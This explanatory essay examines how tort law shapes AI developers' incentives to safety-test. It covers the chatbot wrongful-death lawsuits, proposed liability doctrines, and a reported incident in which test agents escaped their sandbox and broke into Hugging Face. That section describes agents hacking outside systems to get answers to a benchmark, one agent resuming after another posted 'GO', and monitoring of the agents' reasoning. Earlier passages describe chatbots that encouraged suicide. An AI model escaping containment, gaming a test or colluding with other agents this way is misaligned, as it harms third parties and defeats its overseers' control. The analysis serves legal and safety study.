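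If courts always reasoned this way, the company in the example could not use the foreseeability excuse. Not testing would cost it $10 million, so it would test. But a duty to test doesn't help victims who can't prove causation. If they could prove it only one time in ten, not testing would cost $2 million, and the company would again choose not to test.

Wagner's reform therefore changes the rule on causation. A plaintiff would have to show that the manufacturer had not done even minimal testing, that she was exposed to the product in a normal or foreseeable way, and that she suffered a serious harm that the exposure might have caused. The court would then presume that the product caused the harm unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. In the example, not testing would cost the manufacturer close to $20 million. The ordinary rules would apply to a manufacturer that had done minimal testing,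 and one that had run comprehensive tests and found its product safe would be immune from suit.

In the same year, the evidence scholar Margaret Berger proposed a more sweeping rule. According to Pierce's *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*, a plaintiff under Berger's rule would have to prove exposure, an injury of a type that the exposure might cause, and a negligent failure to test or warn. The company could avoid liability only by showing that its substance could not have caused the injury or that another substance did. Berger would also have made managers, directors and shareholders personally liable without limit, to give the people in charge a reason to investigate their products.

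Pierce agreed that the existing rules discourage testing, but he thought both remedies would make things worse. He imagined a man with terminal cancer who had drunk orange juice and coffee every morning for ten years. Both drinks contain substances that cause cancer in animals, and neither seller could prove that its drink was not to blame. The outcome would depend on whether the sellers had tested enough. The cheapest useful test cost less than $10,000, while the tests needed to win approval for a new drug cost an estimated $231 million on average, and courts had sometimes found even those inadequate. Pierce expected courts to find against many companies wrongly and to drive useful products off the market.

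This objection damages Berger's proposal more than Wagner's. Wagner wanted a scientific panel to define minimal testing and suggested one or two short laboratory studies until it did, so a coffee company could protect itself cheaply. She acknowledges a different weakness in her proposal. It would get manufacturers to do some initial testing, but a manufacturer whose test came back positive would have no legal reason to investigate further. It would already have met the minimum, and a plaintiff still couldn't win without much stronger evidence.

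*Daubert and Its Discontents* (Allen and Nafisi, 2010) objects to removing the causation requirement. It argues that the real difficulty is getting judges and jurors to understand expert evidence, and that new liability rules would change who wins without making the findings more accurate. A company might pay for illnesses it did not cause. Wagner would reply that somebody has to bear the cost of not knowing whether a product causes illness, and that the manufacturer could have found out. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) still calls for liability rules that make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know.

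Judges sometimes shift the burden of proof without any reform. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), people living near a Missouri chemical plant could not say which chemicals they had breathed, or how much, because the plant had failed to monitor and record its releases. The appeals court still ruled for them because the plant's own conduct had made proof impossible. A company therefore can't be sure that a court will let it benefit from having no records.

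### What jurors make of a written risk calculation

A company that knows about a danger can also face a larger award. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) presented accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed risks against costs. Even a sound analysis did not protect the company, according to the paper's summary. A company that placed a higher value on a human life, as government agencies do, faced a larger penalty because jurors used that value as a starting point for the award.

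In 1999 a real jury in Los Angeles did something similar, imposing $4.8 billion in punitive damages on General Motors over severe burns to people in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's explicit analysis of fire risks and what design changes would cost.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun was not surprised by the experimental result and pointed to the outcry over the Ford Pinto. In the popular story, Ford used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety improvement to each Pinto, although it expected people to burn. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected this story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the analysis for federal regulators who were considering a rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over. It covered vehicles across the American industry and did not address the rear-end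 collisions that made the Pinto infamous. The value it placed on a life came from the regulators.

The corrected story is more worrying for a company's lawyers, because Ford gained a lasting reputation for callousness from a calculation that followed the government's own method and was about a different issue.

Viscusi's experiments have limits, though. The participants answered alone, while real jurors deliberate. Viscusi (2002) also found in *Punitive Damages* that the size of the award depended on how the analysis was presented at trial, so a good defence lawyer could reduce it. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, he reports that state judges made fewer errors about risk than the jury-eligible participants. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticises a related study by Hastie and Viscusi as a basis for changing the law.

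The experiments also covered a narrower case than safety testing in general. The jurors punished companies that had put a price on a danger and compared it with the cost of removing it. A company that finds a fault and spends $30 million fixing it is much easier to defend, though it faces trouble if the fix is incomplete.

Return to the example, and suppose that the $30 million fix removes only 80 percent of the harm. If the fault is there, $40 million of harm will still occur. Suppose also that the test record lets all the remaining victims prove causation, and that it persuades juries to treble their awards because the company knew of the danger. The company then expects to pay

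$1m + 10% × ($30m + 3 × $40m) = $16m.

If the company doesn't test, and victims can prove causation half the time, it expects to pay $10 million under strict liability. It is better off not testing, even though testing and fixing would reduce the expected harm from $20 million to $4 million. Strict liability alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will look for faults.

The result depends on both new assumptions about the record. Without the trebling, testing would cost $8 million and the company would test. Not testing would become cheaper only if juries increased awards by more than half. If victims could always prove causation without the company's help, not testing would cost $20 million, and testing would be better even with trebled awards.

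A negligence rule could also change the result, because testing can serve as proof of care. If the court accepted that the fix was all that reasonable care required, the company would owe nothing for the remaining harm, and testing would cost $4 million again.

A company could also withdraw the faulty product. If the lost profit were less than $90 million, testing would again be cheaper than not testing, which costs $10 million. A company that depends on a single product, like the keeper of one valuable animal, has the most to lose from learning that the product is faulty.

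### Why an AI developer might not look

Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives AI developers the same reasons not to investigate. Like the stove agent's test log, a developer's findings about its model can help either side in court. Regulators push makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods to test and disclose anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers face no comparable pressure, although he notes that California and New York now require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols.

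He considers this especially troubling for AI because so much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. Outsiders depend on them to learn whether a model might evade human control or help someone build a biological weapon. He argues that finding this out may be the most urgent task in governing AI, and that tort law hinders it.

Wagner's argument doesn't apply to every AI accident, since she was writing about harms that appear late and have many possible causes. If a household agent lights a stove, its logs will probably show that it did, even if the developer never tested for that. The problem is closer to hers when a person who was already ill kills himself after talking to a chatbot, or when nobody can tell which model an attacker used.

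Ramakrishnan thinks changing the liability rule would not remove the incentive. Negligence is worse in one respect, because a record of known risks helps the plaintiff prove carelessness as well as causation. Strict liability leaves the threat of punitive damages in place, and it makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the developer because the plaintiff has to prove little else. In the original example, a record that raised the chance of proving causation from 50% to 100% would increase the expected cost of an unfixed fault by $3 million under negligence and $10 million under strict liability.

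His main example is the choice between two ways of releasing a model. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and give customers access through an interface that logs their use, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and run. Publishing the weights carries a greater risk of misuse, but victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove that the attacker used that model.

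Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion attack if a developer keeps its model on its own servers and logs its use, and a 2 percent chance if it publishes the weights. Victims could trace the attack to the model 90 percent of the time with logs and 30 percent of the time without them. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $9 million if it keeps logs and $6 million if it publishes the weights, so the more dangerous release costs it less because it leaves less evidence.

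A negligence rule can reverse this. If a court would consider the logged release careful and the open one careless, the developer expects to pay nothing for the first and $6 million for the second. The logged release loses this advantage if the developer can give an adequate reason for open release, because then it owes nothing either way.

Developers do test their models, however, and they publish results. OpenAI has cited its public safety scorecard in defending a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a claim about dangerously misaligned behaviour by saying that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks a developer that claimed the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent would risk punitive damages. If he is right, the example's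 70 percent failure rate for negligence claims is too high for AI, and testing is worth more to developers than the example suggests.

Published evaluations are good evidence that liability has not stopped developers from testing, but weaker evidence that developers look hard for dangers they would rather not find. Robins also wanted publishable studies of the Dalkon Shield, and an internal memo described the aim as making "extremely good" results available. To judge published results, a reader would need to know which tests the developer decided not to run. A new European directive provides for compelled disclosure, but this can't produce results from tests that nobody ran.

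Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. They rely partly on a study of nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut. Its work with judges, attorneys and insurers indicated that good governance records can significantly reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. This is useful evidence about what those professionals value, but nuclear operators are closely regulated and can't simply choose to remain ignorant, and jurors may not view such records as judges do. Documentation probably helps a developer that acts on what it finds, but there is less evidence that it helps one that expects to find something it can't fix.

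Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages when a developer harms someone and has not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or has not hired competent, independent investigators. They could also make officers and directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had hired no such investigators. If such penalties tripled the award in the original example, not testing would cost the company $9 million instead of $3 million, and it would test.

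But a plaintiff has to win before any penalty applies. If victims had less than about a 7 percent chance of winning, even trebled damages would not make the $4 million cost of testing worthwhile. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their models' risks and must give independent parties the power to check that they do.

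## Chatbot death lawsuits: safety testing as defence and as evidence

Many of the first tort suits against developers of general-purpose AI concern people who died after talking to chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, over her teenage son's suicide. She also sued Google and the app's two founders. Her lawyers call it the first US wrongful death suit against an AI company, in a memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which concerns a later group of cases against OpenAI.

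In May 2025 a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss Garcia's case. It held that a chatbot built on a large language model is a product, which opened the way to product liability. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the law could give her a remedy, so the court did not find that the chatbot caused the death or that anyone had been careless.

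Ramakrishnan notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and four related ones, so no jury will decide the rest of her case. Other plaintiffs can still use the ruling as an example, but it came from a single trial court and other courts can disagree. A plaintiff whose case survives a motion to dismiss can usually demand the company's internal documents, including its test results, but a jury never sees those documents if the parties then settle.

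### Two accounts of the same tests

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their teenage son killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports claims of wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. On the product claim, the parents argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

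OpenAI filed its answer that November. Much of the dispute concerns how the company tested GPT-4o, the model in question, before releasing it.

| Point in dispute | The Raines' allegations | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of testing | Chief executive Sam Altman moved the launch to May 13, 2024, to beat Google by a day, and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week | OpenAI tested the model thoroughly, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" |
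| Outcome of testing | Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to probe the model for faults | The model passed, as OpenAI's public safety scorecard shows |
| Safeguards | OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm | OpenAI built guardrails into its models and updated them in light of testing |
| Cause of death | ChatGPT encouraged Adam | Adam already had a mental illness |

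Both accounts of the testing could be true, because a model can pass a set of tests in a week. The same evaluation records would then help both sides. OpenAI needs the scores to show that it took care, while the Raines need the dates, the original schedule and the messages from staff who asked for more time. By relying on the scorecard, OpenAI also invites questions about what the tests covered.

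Suppose the scorecard showed that a model responds safely to 99.9 percent of messages about self-harm. That sounds reassuring, and a developer would be glad to show it to a jury. But a troubled user might send 1,000 such messages over several months. If each reply carries the same independent risk, the chance that the user receives at least one unsafe reply is

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%.

The plaintiff's lawyer can calculate this from the developer's own figure. The result would be worse if the safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer. That possibility matters because the plaintiffs in the California cases complain mainly about features that keep people talking, such as a memory that stores intimate details and a tendency to mirror and affirm users' emotions. A test of single messages would provide little evidence about those features.

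The alleged schedule could also hurt OpenAI because, if the company did plan months of evaluation, a jury may treat that plan as its own estimate of how much testing the model needed. The legal standard is reasonable care, regardless of what the company planned, and a week of testing does not automatically fall short of it. But a developer that had planned one week from the start would not have to explain a gap between plan and practice, so planning extensive testing is risky for a company that may not carry it out.

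In the allegation about copyright, the Raines use evidence of control against OpenAI, much as a plaintiff could use a working prototype of a safer stove agent. If OpenAI could already block one kind of conversation, they can argue that a safer design was available. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. Publishing it was sensible, but a plaintiff can read it as a list of what the product lacked.

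Taking part in another company's safety review can also expose a company to a lawsuit. In a separate case, First County Bank sued over the death of a woman whose son killed her, allegedly after ChatGPT validated his delusion that she was plotting against him. The bank alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, "with full knowledge that safety testing had been truncated".

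### Would more testing have helped?

Even if the Raines prove that OpenAI should have tested for longer, they must still connect the missing tests to Adam's death. They might argue that more testing would have revealed the fault, and that OpenAI would then have delayed the release or added a safeguard. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued that this link will be hard for plaintiffs to prove because AI models are opaque.

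Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. He cites, for example, *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 federal appeals case in which Judge Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. If a California court took the same approach, proof that OpenAI had cut its testing short would help the Raines show both carelessness and causation.

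If later and longer tests also missed the fault, OpenAI could argue that the shortened schedule made no difference. This would be a good defence against the claim that OpenAI tested too little, but it would also suggest that the company's best methods could not find a lethal fault in a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

### Where the cases stand

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated *Raine* with eleven other California cases against OpenAI. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a judge was assigned to manage them, so the plaintiffs temporarily could not ask a court to order the release of documents.

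The cases have since moved slowly. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. In April, a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, declined to dismiss or pause a related suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, finding that the state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

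Coordination makes a single set of test records more important. The California cases all allege that GPT-4o is defective, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing plaintiffs. The plaintiffs also predict in their memorandum that OpenAI will use the same defences throughout. OpenAI could therefore benefit from a sound evaluation of GPT-4o in a dozen cases, but could also be hurt in all of them by an embarrassing email about it. The number of suits is still growing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight new complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October.

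### Why developers don't plead unpredictability

OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit fits Ramakrishnan's finding that developers facing claims over misaligned behaviour plead reasonable care rather than claim the behaviour was impossible to predict. OpenAI would find it difficult to argue both, because if it tested how GPT-4o responds to users with mental health problems, it must have anticipated that the model might respond badly.

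A plaintiff can also answer the unpredictability plea by arguing that if the company could not prevent such behaviour, it should not have released the model. Ramakrishnan points to *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Selling the drug is itself the careless act, so the plaintiff doesn't need to identify a precaution that would have made it safe.

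OpenAI has since made a different argument about foreseeability, in response to a woman's lawsuit in a Florida federal court alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI was arguing that it could not predict what a user would do, not that it could not predict its own model, so Ramakrishnan's finding still stands.

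The argument does affect the value of safety evidence from monitoring, though, because what a company can know about its users depends partly on whether it checks their conversations for signs of danger. A good monitoring system will sometimes warn the company, which can then no longer say it had no way of knowing. A company that doesn't monitor can still say this for a while, but Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now watch for signs of mental distress, so industry custom may come to count against a developer that doesn't.

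### Three proposals and one hospital death

Scholars disagree about what courts should do when a developer claims that a failure was unforeseeable. One of Abungu's hypothetical cases shows how their proposals differ. A hospital uses an AI agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the list, and the patient dies.

Suppose the agent did this because it treated a postponed blood test as a sign that the operation was not urgent. The developer had run thousands of simulated schedules, but none included a postponed test. Staff could have overruled the agent, but nobody noticed the change. The patient's family sues the developer.

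Abungu would not let the developer end the case early by pointing to the blood test. He argues that AI systems are opaque because developers make "abstraction choices", preferring accuracy and efficiency to systems that people can interpret and predict, and that the resulting unpredictability should not excuse them from liability. In states where judges consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty, he would have them ask only about broad categories of harm. It is foreseeable that an autonomous agent may malfunction and injure someone, so the developer owed the patient a duty. The jury would then look at the details, including the simulated schedules, to decide whether the developer took reasonable care and whether the death falls within the scope of its liability.

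His most disputable claim is that opacity is a choice. If nobody can build an equally good scheduling agent that is easy to interpret, the developer can only choose whether to sell an opaque one, though that choice may be enough to justify a duty. The more serious limitation of the duty rule is that a developer that spends heavily on making its agent predictable owes the same duty as one that spends nothing, and benefits from that work only when the jury decides whether it took reasonable care.

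Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* would give test evidence a more important role. It argues that ordinary people cannot reliably predict harmful AI behaviour because they expect AI systems to act like humans. The systems' creators could foresee much more if they spent the time and money, but they currently have the least incentive to do so.

Rane therefore proposes that courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than humans do, and that it should not be used where its decisions could well harm people. A creator could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of how its model behaves, with data and code that others can verify. Independent tests on a representative sample of actual uses would also count, as would a review process for new uses of a model that has already passed.

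In the hospital case, the developer would start at a disadvantage because a scheduling error can kill. The developer's simulations would help its defence only if independent testers had drawn them from real hospital schedules, which do include postponed tests. Rane would also ask whether a human could override the agent, so the hospital's failure to notice the change might matter.

Her approach rewards good alignment evidence more directly than Abungu's, but her standard may be too high. Nobody can describe everything a general-purpose model might do, and even a representative sample can miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 schedules. If courts applied the standard strictly, careful developers might conclude they could never meet it and stop trying. A court could avoid this by asking how thorough the tests were for the particular use, which is closer to an ordinary negligence inquiry.

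*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure. Developers would have to prioritise recording the provenance of their workflows. In the hospital case, a good provenance record might show where the information about the blood test came from and which version of the model processed it. This would suggest that the hospital was liable if it had entered the wrong date, or that the developer was liable if the date was correct but the model misjudged what it meant.

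But a complete record may not reveal the cause. Rane warns that even an AI system's creators are unlikely to know exactly what went wrong in a given accident, because the cause is a mixture of inputs, training data, design and safety checks. If the family has to bear the loss when nobody can find the cause, a developer can benefit from keeping poor records. A developer that has to pay unless it can show that the cause lay elsewhere has a strong incentive to keep good ones.

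### When bad behaviour is enough to reach a jury

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine that would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone. This would make the argument about hidden causes less important. His examples of malfunctions include a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself and one that endorses a psychotic user's false belief that his mother wants to murder him. In the stronger version of the doctrine, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

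He reasons that behaviour this bad usually means the developer either failed to use a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. Most of these plaintiffs could eventually find evidence of carelessness, but the cost and uncertainty of looking for it would lower their settlements, and some might not sue.

Plaintiffs may also struggle to find expert witnesses. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the organisations that test frontier models, and some probably still own shares in those companies. The organisations also rely on the companies for access to models, which gives them a reason not to testify against the companies.

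The doctrine resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself, as when a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window. But Ramakrishnan thinks the traditional requirement of exclusive control is a poor way to identify careless AI developers, and he would look at the model's behaviour instead. A developer that proved how closely it controls its model would therefore not strengthen the case against itself.

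Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests three possible tests:

- The behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it.
- The behaviour violates a clear expectation of safety that society holds.
- The behaviour goes against the developer's own specific intentions for the model.

The last test could discourage developers from writing down precisely how their models should behave, because a detailed specification makes it easier to prove that a model departed from it. Ramakrishnan partly addresses this problem by also counting intentions that a developer would be negligent not to have, so a company could not avoid the test by leaving suicide out of its specification.

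The doctrine would also change what test records are worth. Suppose a family sues a developer for $10 million over a chatbot that encouraged a suicide, and the developer's chance of losing depends on its test records as follows. The percentages are invented.

| What the records show | Family must prove carelessness | Developer must prove care |
|---|---|---|
| No useful records | 40% (expected cost $4m) | 85% (expected cost $8.5m) |
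| Sound testing and prompt fixes | 30% (expected cost $3m) | 35% (expected cost $3.5m) |
| A known fault that the developer left unfixed | 80% (expected cost $8m) | 95% (expected cost $9.5m) |

Under the ordinary rule, good records save the developer $1 million compared with having none, while bad records cost it an extra $4 million. If it thinks good and bad records are equally likely, it expects to pay $5.5 million with records, which is $1.5 million more than without them, so it would rather have none. When the developer has to prove that it took care, good records save it $5 million and bad ones cost it an extra $1 million. With the same odds, it now expects to pay $6.5 million with records, which is $2 million less than without them.

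The doctrine thus works mainly by making it expensive to have no records. The milder version, which only permits the jury to infer carelessness, would have a weaker effect. Punitive damages could cancel the incentive to keep records. If juries trebled the award whenever a developer had left a known fault unfixed, the expected cost of keeping records would rise to $16 million, and having none would again be cheaper. A developer confident that it would fix any fault it found could ignore this risk.

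Ramakrishnan considers the objection that the doctrine would leave the public knowing less. A plaintiff who doesn't need to prove carelessness has less reason to search a company's emails, and such searches have exposed dangerous products before. He replies that it would be unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation just because others would benefit from it. He also expects plaintiffs to keep investigating, because evidence of bad conduct increases damages. The Raines' detailed allegations about the launch of GPT-4o support this expectation, although they sued under the existing rules, which gave them an additional reason to look for carelessness.

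### Public warnings and promises

Plaintiffs can also use companies' public statements. For example, OpenAI reported in June 2026, as Ramakrishnan notes, that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. If someone used that model in an attack, the victims could cite the report to show that OpenAI had foreseen this kind of harm, and OpenAI could cite it as evidence that it had looked for the danger.

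A general statement that AI could be catastrophic would help a plaintiff less, because it says little about any particular model.

Even so, executives may respond by speaking less openly, because a frank warning exposes the company to legal risk while mostly benefiting the public. But silence is also legally risky, because the California plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of failing to warn consumers about ChatGPT's dangers, and a company can answer that claim only if it has given a warning. A specific warning to a product's users is therefore more likely to help a company in court than an executive's general remarks about humanity's future.

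Signing a voluntary commitment could also help create a legal duty to victims, if courts accept an argument Ramakrishnan makes. Under existing law a developer often owes no duty to prevent purely financial losses, so a customer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent may have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan would create a duty to take care not to release agents that commit frauds and similar wrongs. He justifies this partly by pointing out that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour. Governments probably held back from some precautions because of those promises, so he argues that developers should not be able to deny responsibility now. He acknowledges that this would extend the usual rule, which requires the victim herself to have relied on the promise.

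## The OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face: is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

The chatbot suits are about models that OpenAI released to the public. In July 2026 its models harmed another company during an internal test, and OpenAI had never planned to sell the one that did most of the damage.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI agents can hack. In each task, an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) switched off safeguards that normally stop its models from doing high-risk cyber work, because it wanted to find the limits of their abilities. It relied on an isolated environment to contain them, but the agents escaped onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might hold the answers to the test, and they broke into its systems to get them.

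OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal research model drove the main attack, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, also took part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. Some agents declined to join in. One stopped because it thought it should not harm a real company's infrastructure, then continued when another agent posted the word "GO". Most of the agents already had the right answers but wrongly believed that the grader required more, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

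The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and on July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. Its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the agents got in. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on July 21.

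### What Hugging Face wanted, and who sued

The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the full records of what the agents did, so that researchers could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power, so that Hugging Face's users could build cyber defences. As of late July, OpenAI had agreed to neither request, and Hugging Face had not sued.

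Hugging Face had reasons not to sue. Delangue said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", the two companies were investigating the break-in together, and OpenAI had given Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work. But when a victim chooses cooperation over a lawsuit, no court assesses damages for the harm.

On September 29, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) explains that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law. LASST says it has standing to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. Hugging Face is not a party, and LASST is not asking for damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging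 Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint, which cites a new California rule that a defendant can't blame its AI for acting autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission or causing such access. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes such an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

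In a claim for damages, OpenAI would need to show that it was careful in July. In a suit for an injunction, like this one, it can also argue that the problem is unlikely to recur, which requires evidence of how well it controls its systems now. LASST argues that the agents will probably break out again and lists other incidents, including an attack on the software service RubyGems in May. OpenAI can point to the stricter isolation and monitoring it has since introduced, if it can show that they work.

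### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, OpenAI could argue that nothing like this had happened before. In July it called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". Its August account makes that defence harder. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams had seen an agent get onto the internet without permission and post messages where other agents could read them. On July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident after heavy agent activity caused an outage, but the leaders handling it did not know what these earlier signs meant, and the hacking tests resumed.

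Courts usually treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer, so OpenAI could not easily claim it didn't know about the May observation. The company concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The LASST suit relies on the same history. It alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

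According to the August account, OpenAI also had a precaution that it did not use in these tests, although it already used it for many of its models. This was monitoring the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Learned Hand's formula shows how much damage this admission could do. Suppose that monitoring the tests would have cost $500,000, that unmonitored tests had a 10 percent chance of leading to a break-in that cost outsiders $20 million, and that monitoring would have prevented three break-ins in four. The precaution would have averted

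10% × 75% × $20m = $1.5m

of expected harm, so leaving it out was careless. OpenAI's best reply would be that nobody in June would have put the chance as high as 10 percent. At 3 percent, monitoring averts only $450,000, and skipping it looks reasonable. Much of the case would therefore depend on how a jury read the warning in May.

Each incident also weakens the defence that an escape was unforeseeable. The day before it admitted responsibility for the break-in, OpenAI described a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model it was testing had tried to breach the Institute's own systems to find the answers to an impossible task. A developer that now runs hacking tests without monitoring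 will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an escape.

By publishing its mistakes, OpenAI has also told every other developer which precautions to take, and a plaintiff can use its report against any that ignored it. The report will help less with a new kind of failure, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

Hugging Face would also have trouble recovering much of its loss, because negligence law often doesn't cover lost data, staff time and money. Ramakrishnan proposes a duty not to release agents that commit frauds and similar wrongs, which would cover hacking. But OpenAI never released its research model, so a court would have to extend the duty to models that a developer runs for its own purposes.

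### A model that nobody sold

Product liability fits the incident even less well, because it applies to sellers. OpenAI did sell access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the injury to Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own use of its models, with the usual safeguards reduced, rather than from anything it had sold.

Ramakrishnan treats this gap as one of the main arguments for relying on negligence. Product liability doesn't cover harm from models that developers use internally, stolen models, or many of the models that developers give away. Internal use is growing because developers want their strongest models to automate AI research. They might also use them to make money directly, for instance by trading on financial markets. A rule that covered only sales would make it cheaper to use a dangerous model internally than to sell it, even if the risk to outsiders were the same.

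Product liability can also discourage safety measures in models that are on sale. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, points out that developers usually write safety goals as things to prevent, such as "do not crash". If courts define a malfunction as any departure from what the maker intended, every harm that such a goal was meant to prevent counts as a malfunction, however careful the design. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". Under that definition, a developer that told its agents never to touch outside systems would have a malfunctioning product the first time one did.

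### Was the test abnormally dangerous?

Whether OpenAI's conduct meets the two requirements of the Restatement (Third) depends on which activity the court has in mind.

Described most narrowly, the activity is testing the hacking abilities of frontier models with their safeguards reduced. Very few companies do this, so it is not in common usage. An abnormally dangerous activity must also pose a serious risk despite reasonable care. This is harder to show, and OpenAI's own report helps the company here. If monitoring would have caught the agents a day early, care can control the risk, and negligence law should govern the case, as it did for the leaking tank car in *Indiana Harbor*.

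That evidence may overstate how well the monitoring works, though. OpenAI's claim is about the system it had in August, and during the investigation it had tuned a monitor on exactly the kinds of behaviour involved in this incident. The monitor might miss a different kind of escape. OpenAI also found that running its models with the ordinary ChatGPT set-up can reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. This is a large improvement, but the number of remaining attempts depends on how many tests are run. If the models attempted an attack in 5 percent of runs before, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.05 percent, or five attempts in every 10,000 runs. One successful attempt could have been enough, since the agents in July shared what they found.

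The isolated environment is better evidence for a plaintiff. OpenAI had tested it beforehand, but the agents still escaped through previously unknown software flaws. This suggests that isolation alone leaves a serious risk, and a court would have to decide whether a serious risk remains when isolation is combined with monitoring.

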